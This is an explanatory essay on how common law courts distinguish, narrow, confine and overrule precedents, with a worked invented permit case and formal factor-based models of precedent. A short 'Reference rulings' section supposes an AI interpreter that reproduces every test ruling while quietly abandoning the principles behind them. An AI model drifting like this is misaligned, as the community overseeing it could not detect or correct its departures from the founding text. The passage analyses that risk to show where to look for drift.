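# Distinguishing and narrowing binding precedent: how interpreters keep past results and abandon their reasons

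## What a precedent requires of later courts

Distinguishing and narrowing are two ways in which a court declines to apply an earlier decision without overruling it. They belong mainly to common law systems, such as those of England and the United States, where courts treat certain past decisions, called precedents, as part of the law. A judge in these systems must follow a precedent even if she thinks it was wrongly decided, unless it does not apply to her case or her court has the power to overrule it. In France, by contrast, the official view is that courts only apply the law that the legislature makes, although French lawyers regularly cite past cases in argument.

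The practice of following precedent is called *stare decisis*, Latin for "to stand by things decided". The US Congressional Research Service describes a vertical and a horizontal form. Vertical stare decisis strictly binds a lower court to the decisions of the courts above it, so a federal court of appeals must apply what the Supreme Court has decided. Horizontal stare decisis concerns a court's own earlier decisions and binds less strictly. The US Supreme Court will overrule itself if it finds a "special justification", or at least "strong grounds", but mere disagreement with the old reasoning is not enough. Judges defend stare decisis because it makes the law predictable and saves courts from reopening settled questions. Critics reply that it also shields mistakes from correction.

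The duty to follow precedent, however strong, applies only where the new case matches the old one in the respects that matter, and no two cases are alike in every respect. A court therefore has to decide whether a precedent applies before it has any reason to consider overruling it. Kozel (2014) argues this in *The Scope of Precedent*, responding to a literature that had mostly studied overruling. Distinguishing and narrowing both happen while the court is deciding whether the precedent applies.

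### The parts of a decision

An invented case makes the parts easier to see. A small town's charter opens the common to every resident, but a council ordinance requires a permit for any gathering there. One Sunday afternoon, Ada Brandt leads a choir of twelve in an hour of singing on the common, without a permit and without charging anyone. The council fines her, she appeals, and the town's highest court cancels the fine. The judges write that residents need no permit for a gathering at which no money changes hands, because such a gathering shuts nobody out of the common. They add that a market stall would be different.

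According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a typical common law judgment has five parts. In Brandt's case, the facts are the choir, the Sunday, the missing permit and the absence of any charge. The legal issue is whether the charter lets the council demand a permit for such an event. The reasoning is what the judges said about shutting people out, the ruling is their statement about money changing hands, and the result is that Brandt wins.

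Lawyers then sort what the judges wrote into two kinds. The holding, or *ratio decidendi*, binds later courts. Everything else is dicta, which later courts may find persuasive but need not follow. The comment on market stalls is a dictum, since nobody in Brandt's case was selling anything. The US Supreme Court once joked that calling a tomato a vegetable in dicta would not oblige it to deny forever after that a tomato is a fruit. But Kozel collects many instances in which the justices have deferred to elaborate frameworks and broad rationales from earlier opinions that went well beyond what the old case needed, and lower courts often defer to Supreme Court dicta outright.

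Judges rarely say which sentence of an opinion is the ratio, and when they do, later courts do not treat the exact wording as binding. The ratio's scope therefore depends largely on how generally a reader describes the facts. In a British case, a woman fell ill after drinking from an opaque bottle of ginger beer that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held that the manufacturer could be liable to her although she had no contract with it. The decision could be read to cover drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Brandt's case could likewise be read to cover choirs, music, or everything residents do on the common.

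### Result, rule or reasons

Suppose the council later fines three organisers who had no permit. One held a free political rally for three hundred people on the common on a Tuesday evening. Another, a dance society, gave a free party for its members and roped off the whole common to keep others out. The third, a juggler, performed and passed round a hat. What Brandt's case requires in each dispute depends on which part of it binds.

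On the narrowest view, only the result of a precedent binds later courts. The town's courts must let off a small unpaid choir on a Sunday, but otherwise they may decide as they think best, as long as their reasoning also fits Brandt's victory. A judge who wanted to fine the rally could reason that three hundred people, unlike a dozen, leave no room for others. The judges in Brandt's case gave a different reason, but she would have won on this one too.

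Tyler (2020), in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent*, calls this approach "facts plus outcome" and finds the US Supreme Court using it in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). In 1935 the Court had upheld limits on the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, reasoning that their duties were not purely executive. *Morrison* concerned an independent prosecutor whose duties were purely executive, so the old reasoning pointed to striking down the limits on dismissing her. The Court instead upheld them under a new test, whether the limits stopped the president from doing his constitutional duty. It kept the 1935 decision as good law because the new test would have produced the same result in that case.

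If instead the stated rule binds, a precedent works much like a small statute. No money changed hands at the rally, so its organisers need no permit. Neither does the dance society, despite its ropes. The juggler's hat takes him outside the rule, so he needs a permit, or at least gets no help from Brandt's case. The rule reading is attractive because it makes the law predictable, since citizens can read the sentence and act on it. Larry Alexander, who defends this reading, compared three models of the scope of precedent in *Precedential Constraint, its Scope and Strength* (2011) and judged only one of them both constraining and coherent. But the rule reading has trouble accounting for the exceptions that common lawyers find every day and that the earlier court never mentioned. Those lawyers think the exceptions were already in the law, not that they are amending the rule.

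A third group of theorists holds that a precedent's reasons are what bind later courts. If the point of Brandt's case was that free gatherings shut nobody out, the dance society loses, because its ropes shut people out, and the juggler has a good argument, because anyone may watch him without paying. The reasons therefore cover less than the rule in the first dispute and more in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry objects that if the reasons bound courts, every good analogy to Brandt's case would bind them too, whereas courts treat analogies as merely persuasive.

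The entry describes a more modest version, in which later courts are bound by how the earlier court weighed the reasons on the facts before it. The judges in Brandt decided that a free event open to all counted for more than the council's interest in permits. Later judges must accept that weighing as correct, but they may ask whether a new fact, such as the wear that three hundred people cause to the grass, tips the balance the other way. Formal models of precedent build on this idea.

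Judges also disagree about what counts as a holding. Tyler finds at least four definitions in recent Supreme Court opinions. Suppose Brandt's judges had also ruled on two other points she raised, deciding that twelve singers are a "gathering" under the ordinance and that the fine was not too large. Under one test, a statement is part of the holding only if the opposite statement would have changed the outcome. Neither ruling passes, because Brandt would have won anyway. Under another test, the statement need only be a step in the court's path to its conclusion. The ruling on "gathering" passes, because the judges had to consult the charter only after deciding that the ordinance covered the choir. Chief Justice John Roberts used a similar argument to defend part of his 2012 opinion on the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dismissed that part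 as an essay. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit and the state courts of Arizona, Illinois, Maryland and Minnesota count any express ruling on an issue in the case, which would include the ruling on the fine.

The justices argued openly about results and reasons in the Supreme Court's *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), which held that state juries must be unanimous to convict. The obstacle was *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972), which had let convictions by divided state juries stand. Four of the five justices who voted for that result thought the Constitution did not require unanimity at all. The fifth, Lewis Powell, thought it did, but only in federal trials. A majority therefore agreed on a clear result but not on the reason for it.

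Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in *Ramos* that a decision's reasoning is usually what gives it force in later cases, and that *Apodaca*'s bare judgment had settled the dispute only for its own parties. Justice Samuel Alito answered in dissent that the result was itself a precedent, under which a challenge to the lack of unanimity fails if a state court convicts on the votes of at least ten of twelve jurors. Gorsuch replied that the word "state" in that formula came from Powell's reasoning, and that the other four justices had drawn no such line. Even someone who wants to follow only a result has to describe it, and choosing a description brings reasons back in. Gorsuch did not speak for the Court here, since only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, according to SCOTUSblog's case page *Ramos v. Louisiana*.

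One current dispute is over orders that give a result but no reasons. The Supreme Court often rules on urgent requests without explanation, and the Trump administration has accused lower courts of "flouting" those rulings. More than 175 former judges responded in a brief that unexplained emergency orders do not bind other cases, according to *Stare decisis amicus brief* (2026), a post on a Californian appellate law blog. Courts seem to take a different view in practice. McFadden and Kapoor (2026) report that the Supreme Court and lower courts across the country regularly rely on emergency decisions as binding precedent.

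A court that accepts the reasons of an earlier decision can still narrow them by treating facts that the earlier judges recorded but did not rely on as necessary to the outcome. Brandt's choir was small, sang on a Sunday and stayed an hour, and a later judge might decide that all of this mattered. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, proves that if courts may do this without limit, the stated reasons stop constraining anyone and only the results still bind. The proof does not show that reasons never bind, because it covers only unlimited reinterpretation, and Mullins goes on to argue for limits.

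### Four ways to use a precedent, and two ways to reject its principle

Richard Re, in *Narrowing Precedent in the Supreme Court* (2014), sorts the uses of precedent into four categories, according to whether the precedent, on its best reading, covers the new case and whether the court applies it.

| | Best reading covers the case | Best reading does not cover the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Court applies the precedent** | Follow | Extend |
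| **Court does not apply it** | Narrow | Distinguish |

If the sentence about money changing hands is the best reading of Brandt's case, a court follows the precedent when it cancels a fine for a free poetry reading. It extends the precedent when it relies on the case to protect the juggler and his hat. It distinguishes the precedent when it upholds a fine on a market stall, where plenty of money changes hands. It narrows the precedent when it accepts that the best reading protects free gatherings of any size but upholds the fine on the rally because Brandt's choir was small. Re regards narrowing as the most troublesome of the four because it takes away some of a decision's force in cases where that force ought to apply.

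The table's categories depend on the idea that a precedent has a best reading. A judge who believes that only results bind would say that Brandt's case never covered the rally, and would put the fine under "distinguish". Two judges can therefore issue the same order in the same dispute, one distinguishing and the other narrowing. They disagree about what the old case covered, though neither may have written that view down.

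Lawyers often call narrowing "distinguishing" too, which blurs the line further. Courts that narrow a precedent also tend to describe what they are doing in milder terms. In *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation* (2007), the leading opinion declined to apply a 1968 precedent on taxpayers' right to sue, but said it left the precedent as it had found it. Re counts the case as narrowing. Barry Friedman, a critic of narrowing, calls it "stealth overruling", a label Re disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry uses "distinguishing" even where the new case falls within the old ratio, so some of its examples would be narrowing on Re's scheme. Below, "distinguishing" means leaving a precedent the full scope that its best reading gives it, and "narrowing" means reducing that scope.

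Overruling is one of two further moves that reject the principle itself. A court that overrules a precedent openly declares that the decision is no longer law. Brandt's court might announce that the charter allows the council to require permits for every gathering, paid or free, and that it was wrong to let her off. The next small choir to sing without a permit would then have to pay the fine.

Confining a case to its facts is stranger. Rice and Boeglin (2019), in *Confining Cases to Their Facts*, break it into two steps. First the court repudiates the case's principle, declaring it no longer good law in general, and replaces it with another. Then it keeps the old result for cases with the same facts. Brandt's court would announce the same new view of the charter, that every gathering may need a permit, but add that small unpaid choirs on Sundays remain exempt because of her case. Nothing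 in the new principle explains the exemption, which survives only because the town once decided it that way.

All these techniques except overruling leave the original result in place:

| What the later court does with Brandt's case | If the same choir sings again | What happens to the old principle |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishes it | No fine | It governs everything it did before |
| Narrows it | No fine | It governs fewer cases |
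| Confines it to its facts | No fine | A contrary principle replaces it, except on the same facts |
| Overrules it | Fine | It is no longer law |

### Reference rulings

An observer who saw only the middle column could not tell the first three rows apart. This is a problem for anyone who checks an interpreter by its results, whether or not the interpreter is a court. Suppose a community gives its charter, whose text is fixed, to an AI interpreter, an AI system with authority to apply a founding text to new cases. To test whether the system stays faithful, its designers assemble a set of reference rulings, decided cases that it must reproduce, and include Brandt's. The system passes on her case because it cancels her fine every time. A system that had narrowed her case to groups of a dozen would also pass, as would one that had dropped the principle and kept an exception for Sunday choirs.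 Their rulings would differ only in a case like the rally, which is not in the set. The test therefore detects overruling but none of the other departures in the table.

Judges have long kept the results of precedents while abandoning the reasons for them. The written record shows how they did it and includes complaints from colleagues who noticed. It gives some idea of how far an AI interpreter could drift from the principles of its founding text while still reproducing every reference ruling, and where to look for that drift.

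## How a distinction is drawn and what makes it fair

A lawyer who wants a court not to apply a precedent first decides which facts of the old case mattered to the outcome and how generally to describe them. She then looks for a difference in the new case and argues that it justifies a different result. Leggatt (2024), a UK Supreme Court judge, defines distinguishing in nearly these terms in *Precedent in English Law* and adds that the difference must be significant. Most of the disagreement is about what makes a difference significant.

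### From the old facts to the new case

In *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s, water escaped from a reservoir on the defendant's land and flooded the plaintiff's mine. The courts made the defendant pay without any proof that he had been careless. Lawyers call the facts that counted towards the result the material facts. Nobody thinks the year was one of them, but the escape plainly was. It is harder to say what escaped, because it can accurately be described as water, as a liquid stored in bulk, or as something that does harm once it gets loose.

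The outcome of *Jones v Festiniog Railway* (1868), in which sparks from a locomotive caused damage, depended on how the court described *Rylands*. If *Rylands* was about stored water, it had no bearing on sparks, and the railway owed nothing unless somebody proved carelessness. If it was about dangerous things, the railway had to pay. The judge, Colin Blackburn, had also written the leading judgment in *Rylands*. He could have distinguished it by limiting its rule to stored water, but he stated the rule as one about bringing or using "a thing of a dangerous nature" on one's land, and the railway lost. Exchange Chambers' *Fire Damage to Property and the Non-negligent Defendant* reproduces the passage. Blackburn also noted that the company had no express power from Parliament to run the engine, so a railway that did have such a power could try to distinguish *Jones*.

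Interpreters face a similar choice with every material fact. Leggatt lists questions about *Rylands* that lawyers have argued over ever since, including whether the rule is limited to certain kinds of activity, whether the defendant's use of the land must be abnormal, whether the claimant must be a neighbouring landholder, and whether the rule covers injuries to people. If each of these four questions has two possible answers, the rule has sixteen possible versions. The man with the flooded mine wins under all of them, so his victory cannot show which is right. Later courts have settled some of the questions. According to a law report in the Estates Gazette, for example, nobody can recover damages for death or personal injury under the rule, and it can extend to fire in an appropriate case.

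Rupert Cross and Jim Harris wrote in a standard English textbook that the rule in *Rylands* is as much a rule of law as the statute that requires two witnesses to a will. Leggatt disagrees because the statute has fixed words and *Rylands* does not. American judges face the same difficulty. Kozel asks whether a decision that protects a corporation's right to take part in a referendum also covers elections between candidates.

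Sometimes a lawyer cannot distinguish a precedent by redescribing it and needs a new fact. In *Nichols v Marsland* (1876), the defendant owned a chain of ornamental lakes that had stood for many years without causing damage. On 18 June 1872, after extraordinary rain, the dams gave way and the water carried off the county's bridges downstream. Stored water had escaped and done harm, so the case fell under *Rylands* on any description. The jury found that the owner had not been negligent, but *Rylands* does not require negligence. It also found that nobody could reasonably have anticipated so great a flood. In the passage quoted on E-Law Resources' page *Nichols v Marsland (1876) 2 ExD 1*, Lord Justice Mellish treated this as a finding that an act of God had caused the escape, and the owner won. The court recognised an exception for a kind of event that *Rylands* had not involved.

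### Who decides which facts were material

Arthur Goodhart, an American-born jurist who taught at Oxford, gave the best-known account of material facts in a 1930 article. He wrote that a judge creates law "by his choice of the material facts". *Determining the Ratio Decidendi of a Case* (2018), a student essay with the same title as Goodhart's article, tries to refute that claim. On Goodhart's account, a reader who wants to know what a case decided should look for the facts the judge treated as material and the result he reached on them, rather than rely on the rule he announced. This approach is attractive because judges often announce no rule, or one far wider than the dispute required.

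Grant Lamond, the legal philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on precedent, tests the idea on a case about a trust. A trustee, who looks after property for a beneficiary, wrongfully gives it to a third person, who accepts it in good faith and pays nothing. The court orders her to give it back. The fact that she paid nothing is surely material, but it can be described in several ways: she gave nothing at all in return, less than the property was worth, less than a reasonable price, less than the beneficiary would have accepted, or less than the trustee could have got on the open market. If a second recipient pays half the market price, some of these descriptions fit her and others do not. A reader who has set aside the court's reasoning has no way to choose among them.

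Lamond takes this objection from the Australian legal theorist Julius Stone, who thought it fatal to Goodhart's method. Stone argued that because each material fact can be described at several levels of generality, one decision supports many possible holdings, and the later court selects one. The snail in the ginger beer is one of his examples.

Lücke defends Goodhart by tightening his terms. In this version, "facts" means the actual facts of the old case, which later judges compare by analogy with the facts of their own cases, and "material" means important for justifying the decision. Judges can then choose among the descriptions of the price, but only by asking why the recipient lost. To answer that, they have to go back to the court's reasons, which Goodhart's method was supposed to do without.

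In *The Bramble Bush*, his lectures to beginning law students, Llewellyn (1930) said that American courts used two contradictory doctrines of precedent. On the strict view, a later court identifies what was actually in dispute in the old case and discards every statement that went further. At its most extreme, this limits the old rule to "redheaded Walpoles in pale magenta Buick cars". On the loose view, a court has decided every point on which it chose to rest its decision, however broad the wording and however little the facts required it. Judges apply the strict view to precedents they dislike and the loose view to those they find useful, sometimes in the same opinion. Llewellyn regarded both as legitimate. He advised students to read each case twice, first for the broadest rule a friendly court could draw from it and then for the narrowest a hostile court would have to accept.

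He also noticed that the strict view is harder to use, because anybody can quote a sentence from an old opinion but it takes skill to show that the sentence was beside the point. A clumsy judge is therefore less able than a clever one to escape a bad precedent. Lord Denning, an English judge known for finding ways round precedents, gave an extreme example of the strict view in a 1959 case. He wrote that an earlier House of Lords decision about a paint shop might bind the court "if there is another such paint shop anywhere" but bound it for nothing else.

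Llewellyn thought that a court could give a precedent either its widest or its narrowest value and still be "respectable, traditionally sound, dogmatically correct". This is hard to dispute as a description of what courts get away with, but judges do not regard every distinction as equally good. Henry Friendly, an American appeals judge, complained in a letter quoted by Re that the language of his colleagues' opinions made him "feel obliged to make distinctions that really do not stand up". He evidently had some standard in mind, and legal philosophers have tried to say what it is.

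### Raz's two conditions

In *The Authority of Law* (1979), Joseph Raz argued that precedents lay down rules and that a court changes a precedent's rule when it distinguishes the precedent. In his view, the court may change the rule only within two limits. The new rule must keep all the original conditions and add a further one, and it must still justify the result of the old case.

In the trust case, the old rule is that a person must return trust property if she received it in breach of trust and paid nothing for it. Suppose a second recipient, before she learns of the trust, uses the gift as security for a loan. A court may add a condition and hold that recipients must return such property unless they have relied on the gift to their detriment. Both old conditions remain, and the first recipient still loses because she had not relied on the gift. The court may not excuse every recipient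 who acted in good faith, because the first recipient did too, and that rule would have let her keep the property. It also may not replace the payment condition with one about honesty.

The exception for floods in *Nichols v Marsland* also meets Raz's test. A landowner is otherwise still liable for stored water that escapes, and the owner of the flooded mine in *Rylands v Fletcher* still wins, because no extraordinary storm caused that escape.

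A judge can respect these limits and still undermine the reason for the earlier decision. Ada Brandt's case held that unpaid gatherings on the common need no permit because they shut nobody out. Suppose that no passer-by joined in with her choir, and a later judge rules that a free gathering needs no permit provided that no strangers join in. The judge has kept the old conditions and added one, and Brandt would still win. But a closed club can now meet without a permit, while an open picnic needs one if strangers join in, so the new condition penalises the openness that won Brandt her case.

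Raz's conditions limit a court's power to distinguish a precedent but leave open how a judge should use that power. Any fact that differs between the precedent and the new case would satisfy them, even the day of the week. The philosopher John Horty has proved that when the conditions are applied to all past cases at once, they match the reason model, a formal theory in which a precedent binds through the reason the court gave.

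Lamond discusses two ways to tighten the limits. The later court could make only those changes that the earlier court would have made if it had faced the new facts, an idea he links to Raz. Or courts could apply a presumption against distinguishing that only a strong reason could overcome, as the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer proposed. Either would stop the judge who penalised the open picnic. Lamond replies that courts follow neither practice. They sometimes consider what the earlier judges would have done, but they also draw distinctions without asking this, and they do not generally begin with a presumption against distinguishing. McBride (2018) contends in *No Reasons* that Lamond's account of Raz is inaccurate in important ways.

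### Differences that bear on the rule's purpose

Critics of the US Supreme Court have applied a more demanding standard. In 2003 the Court allowed a University of Michigan law school to consider race in admissions to obtain a diverse student body. Four years later, in *Parents Involved*, it struck down two school districts' plans that considered race in assigning pupils to schools. The majority said that the earlier decision had relied on considerations special to universities. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied, in a passage quoted by Re, that the distinction was "unrelated to any difference in principle" and of a kind that law students learn to despise in their first year. Friedman, who complains of stealth overruling, similarly argues that a court should either apply a precedent to the cases its rationale covers or say that it is rejecting the rationale.

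On this view, a difference between two cases counts only if it bears on the purpose of the old rule. The judge who wanted permits for open picnics fails this test, because strangers joining in is no reason to think anyone was shut out. A court could fairly distinguish the dance society, because its ropes did shut people out.

The test is only as definite as the rule's purpose, and judges can describe a purpose, like a fact, at different levels of generality. Steele and Merkin, in *Insurance between neighbours*, quote the jurist Frederick Pollock, who in 1886 called the rule in *Rylands* a "duty of insuring safety". If its purpose is to make people who create a risk pay for the damage, it should not matter how heavy the rain was, and the decision on the ornamental lakes looks arbitrary. But Pollock confined the duty to harm "not due to some cause beyond human foresight and control", and the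 exception fits that fuller statement exactly. He was writing ten years after the court made the exception, so it may have influenced his account of the purpose.

The dispute over *Parents Involved* centered on the same difficulty. The majority and Dworkin agreed that a distinction needs a reason, but disagreed about whether the 2003 decision was about diversity in education generally or about the freedom of universities to choose their students. A critic can use a purpose test to expose a judge who offers no reason for a distinction, but if the judge offers a narrower account of the purpose, the critic first has to show that her own account is better.

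Lamond objects that the test also excludes distinctions that lawyers regard as good. The recipient who borrowed against the trust property has not weakened the original case for returning it, since the trustee still had no right to give it away and the recipient still paid nothing. But she would suffer a loss if she had to return it, and that separate consideration may outweigh the original justification without weakening it. Lamond says that in practice any good argument can support a distinction, whether or not the earlier court considered it.

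One answer, which Lamond associates with Dworkin and Michael Moore, is to look beyond the purpose of the single precedent to the principles that best justify the whole body of past results. Those principles might well protect people who rely on gifts. But the more law a judge consults, the less any one precedent controls her. Dworkin's version even lets her treat some past decisions as mistakes and limit their influence.

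### Is distinguishing a kind of overruling?

Larry Alexander rejected the practice of distinguishing a precedent by narrowing its rule in *Constrained by Precedent* (1989). If a precedent lays down a rule, he argued, a judge who adds an exception replaces that rule with another. Suppose the rule is that anyone who receives misapplied trust property without paying for it must return it. A judge who excuses recipients who relied on the gift has overruled that rule in part, even though she has only made it narrower and kept the old result. On his view, a judge whose court has no power to overrule the precedent has no power to add the exception either.

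If Alexander is right, a court distinguishes a precedent only when the new facts fall outside the old rule as it stood, and a later court that adds an exception the rule did not state is at best narrowing the precedent.

Raz could accept much of this and still deny the conclusion. On his account, distinguishing does change the law, but it is a smaller power than overruling, and a legal system may grant it to courts that cannot overrule. A judge who overrules can adopt any new rule, including one under which the old winner would have lost, while a judge who distinguishes must keep every condition of the old rule and the result of the old case.

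That is coherent, but Lamond and Leggatt both find it strange. England's Court of Appeal could not overrule a decision of the House of Lords, yet under Raz's account it could amend the rule the Lords had laid down, as could every court below it. Neither writer sees why a legal system would want this. Lamond adds that the power undercuts the main reason for having rules, which is to treat a class of cases alike despite their differences and so let people predict what will happen to them.

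Lamond (2005), in *Do Precedents Create Rules?*, therefore attacks Alexander's premise. He argues that a precedent creates no rule, only a weighing of reasons that later courts must accept. The ratio lists the facts that the court found decisive, and it settles later cases only if other things are equal. A judge who finds that a new fact justifies a different result has not altered the earlier ruling, because the earlier court never considered that fact. Sinclair (2003), in *What Is the “R” in “IRAC”?*, supports this by comparing precedents with statutes. A statute still binds after the reasons for it have disappeared, whereas a court may distinguish or overrule a precedent whose reasons no longer hold. But a judge may not depart from a precedent merely because she would weigh the same values differently. Leggatt answers Alexander much as Lamond does, arguing that courts interpret past cases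 much like statutes, which they have no power to amend.

Lamond's account carries its own test of a fair distinction. A later court may not rely on a fact that was already present in the old case, even if the old judges never mentioned it in the ratio, because to do so implies that they weighed the reasons wrongly. If Brandt's choir annoyed the neighbours, nobody can fine the next choir for being just as annoying. Nor is it enough to find a new fact. The court must ask whether that fact makes a better case against the old result than the old facts did. The three tests give different answers for the distinctions discussed so far, and for a further one between gifts of land and gifts of goods:

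| Proposed distinction | Raz | Purpose | Lamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| This recipient acted in good faith, as the first one did | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| This gift was land, and the first was goods | Fair | Unfair | Unfair, unless land raises special concerns |
| This recipient borrowed against the gift | Fair | Doubtful | Fair, if the loss is serious enough |
| Strangers joined this gathering | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
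| Nobody could have foreseen this flood | Fair | Depends how one states the purpose | Fair |

Alexander doubts that judges can make the comparison Lamond asks for. A judge might think that the first trust case was wrong and that honest recipients should always keep what they were given. The second recipient has borrowed a modest sum against the gift, and the judge must decide whether that loan would change the result for somebody who accepted the first decision as correct. She can't rely on how she would weigh the reasons herself, because on that view the first recipient should have won. She can learn from the old judgment who won but perhaps not by how much, and the loan might be enough to reverse a close decision but not a clear one.

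This difficulty affects some cases more than others. A judge doesn't need precise weights to see that strangers joining a picnic is no argument for a permit, or that the difference between land and goods is irrelevant if nothing about land strengthens the recipient's claim. Precise weights matter when the new fact is a real reason but its strength is uncertain, as with the modest loan. A judge who dislikes the precedent can then overrate the loan while still following Lamond's method, and readers of her judgment may be unable to tell.

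Alexander would instead have judges apply the rule as stated until a court with the power to overrule it does so. That would make such evasion easier to spot, but judges would have to order the return of the property however much the recipient had lost. They would also still need to use judgement because, as another Supreme Court judge, Sales (2025), said in a speech, "no rule governs its own application". For example, they would have to decide whether a recipient who had given a token sum had paid.

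## How much past results constrain: formal models of precedent

Formal models make it possible to count the future disputes a precedent settles, which lawyers don't do when they call a precedent strong or weak. Researchers describe every dispute in a small, fixed vocabulary, which leaves out much of what judges care about, and then state exactly which future cases a past decision settles. Anyone can then work out how much less a precedent settles after a later court narrows it or starts considering a new kind of fact.

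### Factors, cases and consistency

The models grew out of research on artificial intelligence and law. Most of them describe a dispute by its factors, which are facts that each count for one side. A much-used list comes from CATO, a 1990s program that taught law students to argue from past trade secret cases. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon 2021) reprints its 26 factors, thirteen for each side. For example, it counts for the plaintiff if the defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees, and for the defendant if the plaintiff had told outsiders the secret. The absence of a factor usually counts for neither side, so a defendant's case is no stronger because there was no bribe.

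The permit disputes on the town common give a smaller example. Suppose that ten factors matter:

| Counts for the resident | Counts for the council |
|---|---|
| Nobody pays | The gathering is noisy |
| Fewer than twenty people come | It takes place at a busy hour |
| It lasts an hour at most | It closes off part of the common |
| The organisers clean up afterwards | It damages the grass |
| The neighbours had notice | It goes on after dark |

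Each of the ten factors is either present or absent, so there are 1,024 possible cases. Ada Brandt's choir charged nothing, had twelve members and sang for an hour, but it was noisy and sang on a busy Sunday afternoon. Her case has three factors in her favour and two against. She won because the choir charged nothing. The models record a precedent as a set of factors, a reason and a result. The reason consists of one or more of the factors that favoured the winner.

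A decision of this kind ranks reasons. Brandt's judges decided that the absence of any charge outweighed the noise and the busy hour together. It must then also outweigh the noise alone, and a free gathering whose organisers clean up must have a stronger claim still. In symbols, let *W* be the set of factors that favoured the winner, *L* the set that favoured the loser, and *R* the court's reason, which is part of *W*. The case ranks a reason *U* for the losing side below a reason *V* for the winning side whenever

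*U* ⊆ *L* and *R* ⊆ *V*,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". A set of past cases is consistent if its decisions never rank the same two reasons in opposite orders.

### The reason model and the result model

Horty (2011), in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, built the reason model on this idea of consistency, developing a proposal of Lamond's. A later court may decide a new case either way, provided that its decision and its reason leave the whole set of cases consistent. Suppose the new case has a set of factors *W′* for the side that won the precedent and a set *L′* for the other side. The precedent forces the same result exactly when

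*R* ⊆ *W′* and *L′* ⊆ *L*.

For a precedent to bind, the new case must contain the old reason, and the side that lost before must have no new factors in its favour. Suppose, for example, that a gathering is free and noise is the only factor favouring the council. A court that fined the organisers would have to rank noise above the absence of a charge, but Brandt's judges ranked them the other way round.

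Horty's result model, which he now prefers to call the *a fortiori* model, ignores the reason that the court gave. A precedent forces a new case only if that case is at least as strong for the winning side in every respect:

*W* ⊆ *W′* and *L′* ⊆ *L*.

The only change is that *W*, all the factors on the winner's side, replaces *R*. Forty people who hold a free poetry reading that lasts a whole busy afternoon win under the reason model, because nobody paid and the choir had also sung at a busy hour. The result model leaves their case open, because Brandt's gathering was smaller and shorter.

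Even when the precedent does not force a result, the reason model limits the reasons a judge may give. Suppose the free political rally was noisy and damaged the grass. A judge may fine its organisers for the damage, or for the damage and the noise together, but not for the noise alone, because Brandt's judges considered noise and found it was not enough. Her reason must include at least one factor that the council lacked in the earlier case.

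### Counting the cases that one precedent settles

The number of possible cases that Brandt's victory settles depends heavily on which part of it binds:

| What binds later courts | What the new case must be like | Cases forced, out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| The result, on identical facts only | The same in all ten respects | 1 |
| The result model | Free, small and short, with no council factor except noise and a busy hour | 2² × 2² = 16 |
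| The reason model | Free, with no council factor except noise and a busy hour | 2⁴ × 2² = 64 |
| The rule "if nobody pays, no permit", without exceptions | Free | 2⁹ = 512 |

Under the result model, for example, three of the resident's factors must be present and the other two are optional, which gives four combinations. Noise and a busy hour are also optional, which gives four combinations of the council's factors, since its other factors must be absent. The reason model requires only one of the resident's factors, so the other four are optional.

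Even 64 overstates what the precedent adds, because in 16 of those cases no council factor is present and a court would hardly need Brandt's case to let the organisers off. The figures are also counts of combinations and do not show how often each will reach a court. If most gatherings on the common are free, quiet and by daylight, the precedent will settle many more than 64 in every 1,024 real disputes.

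The other 960 cases are open under the reason model, but a court's decisions in them must also be consistent with one another. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, treat a body of precedents as a partial specification of a classifier, a function that assigns an outcome to every possible set of facts. They prove that a set of precedents is consistent if and only if some classifier reproduces their outcomes and never reverses an outcome when the winner's position gets stronger.

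Brandt's case allows more than 10⁷⁴ such classifiers. We can construct them by giving each of the 1,024 cases one point for every resident factor that is present and one for every council factor that is absent. The resident wins whenever the score is six or more, and the council wins whenever it is four or less, except in one case where the precedent requires a win for the resident. Exactly 252 cases score five. Brandt's case forces six of these, and a court may decide each of the other 246 either way, because no case is at least as strong as a different case with the same score. That gives 2²⁴⁶ ways of deciding every dispute on the common, all of which respect both Brandt's victory and the reason for it. Further precedents reduce the number, but it takes a great many of them to leave only one classifier.

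### Why rules with exceptions give the same answer

The gap between 512 and 64 comes from exceptions. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty proved that adding exceptions to a rule, within Raz's limits, gives the same results as the reason model.

The permit example shows why they agree. The rule that a free gathering needs no permit covers 512 cases. A judge who wants to fine the organisers of a free gathering has to write an exception that mentions something in the council's favour. If everything on the council's side was also present in Brandt's case, any such exception would have applied to Brandt too, and she would have lost. So the judge can write an acceptable exception only if the new gathering closed off part of the common, damaged the grass or went on after dark. At least one of these is true in 448 of the cases. In the other 64, the reason model forces a decision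 for the organisers.

Horty concludes that courts are best understood as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons in response to particular disputes, rather than as writing and amending rules. His proof weakens the objection that Raz's two limits look arbitrary, because they are what consistency with past rankings requires. It does not show that judges actually think in terms of such a ranking.

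The equivalence holds only for exceptions that rest on factors for the losing side. Raz's conditions also let a judge add requirements that the old winner merely happened to meet, like the one about strangers joining in. If a judge requires a free gathering to have fewer than twenty people, the poetry reading loses its protection even though Brandt's judges had already rejected every argument the council has against it. Horty calls this negative distinguishing and regards it as overruling by implication. Cross and Harris, like Raz, treat it as part of the ordinary power to restrict a precedent's scope, and Lamond says that for most purposes the label makes no difference.

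### Distinguishing adds constraint and narrowing removes it

Mullins argues that the label does matter, because distinguishing a precedent keeps the old ranking of reasons and adds to it, whereas reading a new requirement into the old reason removes part of that ranking.

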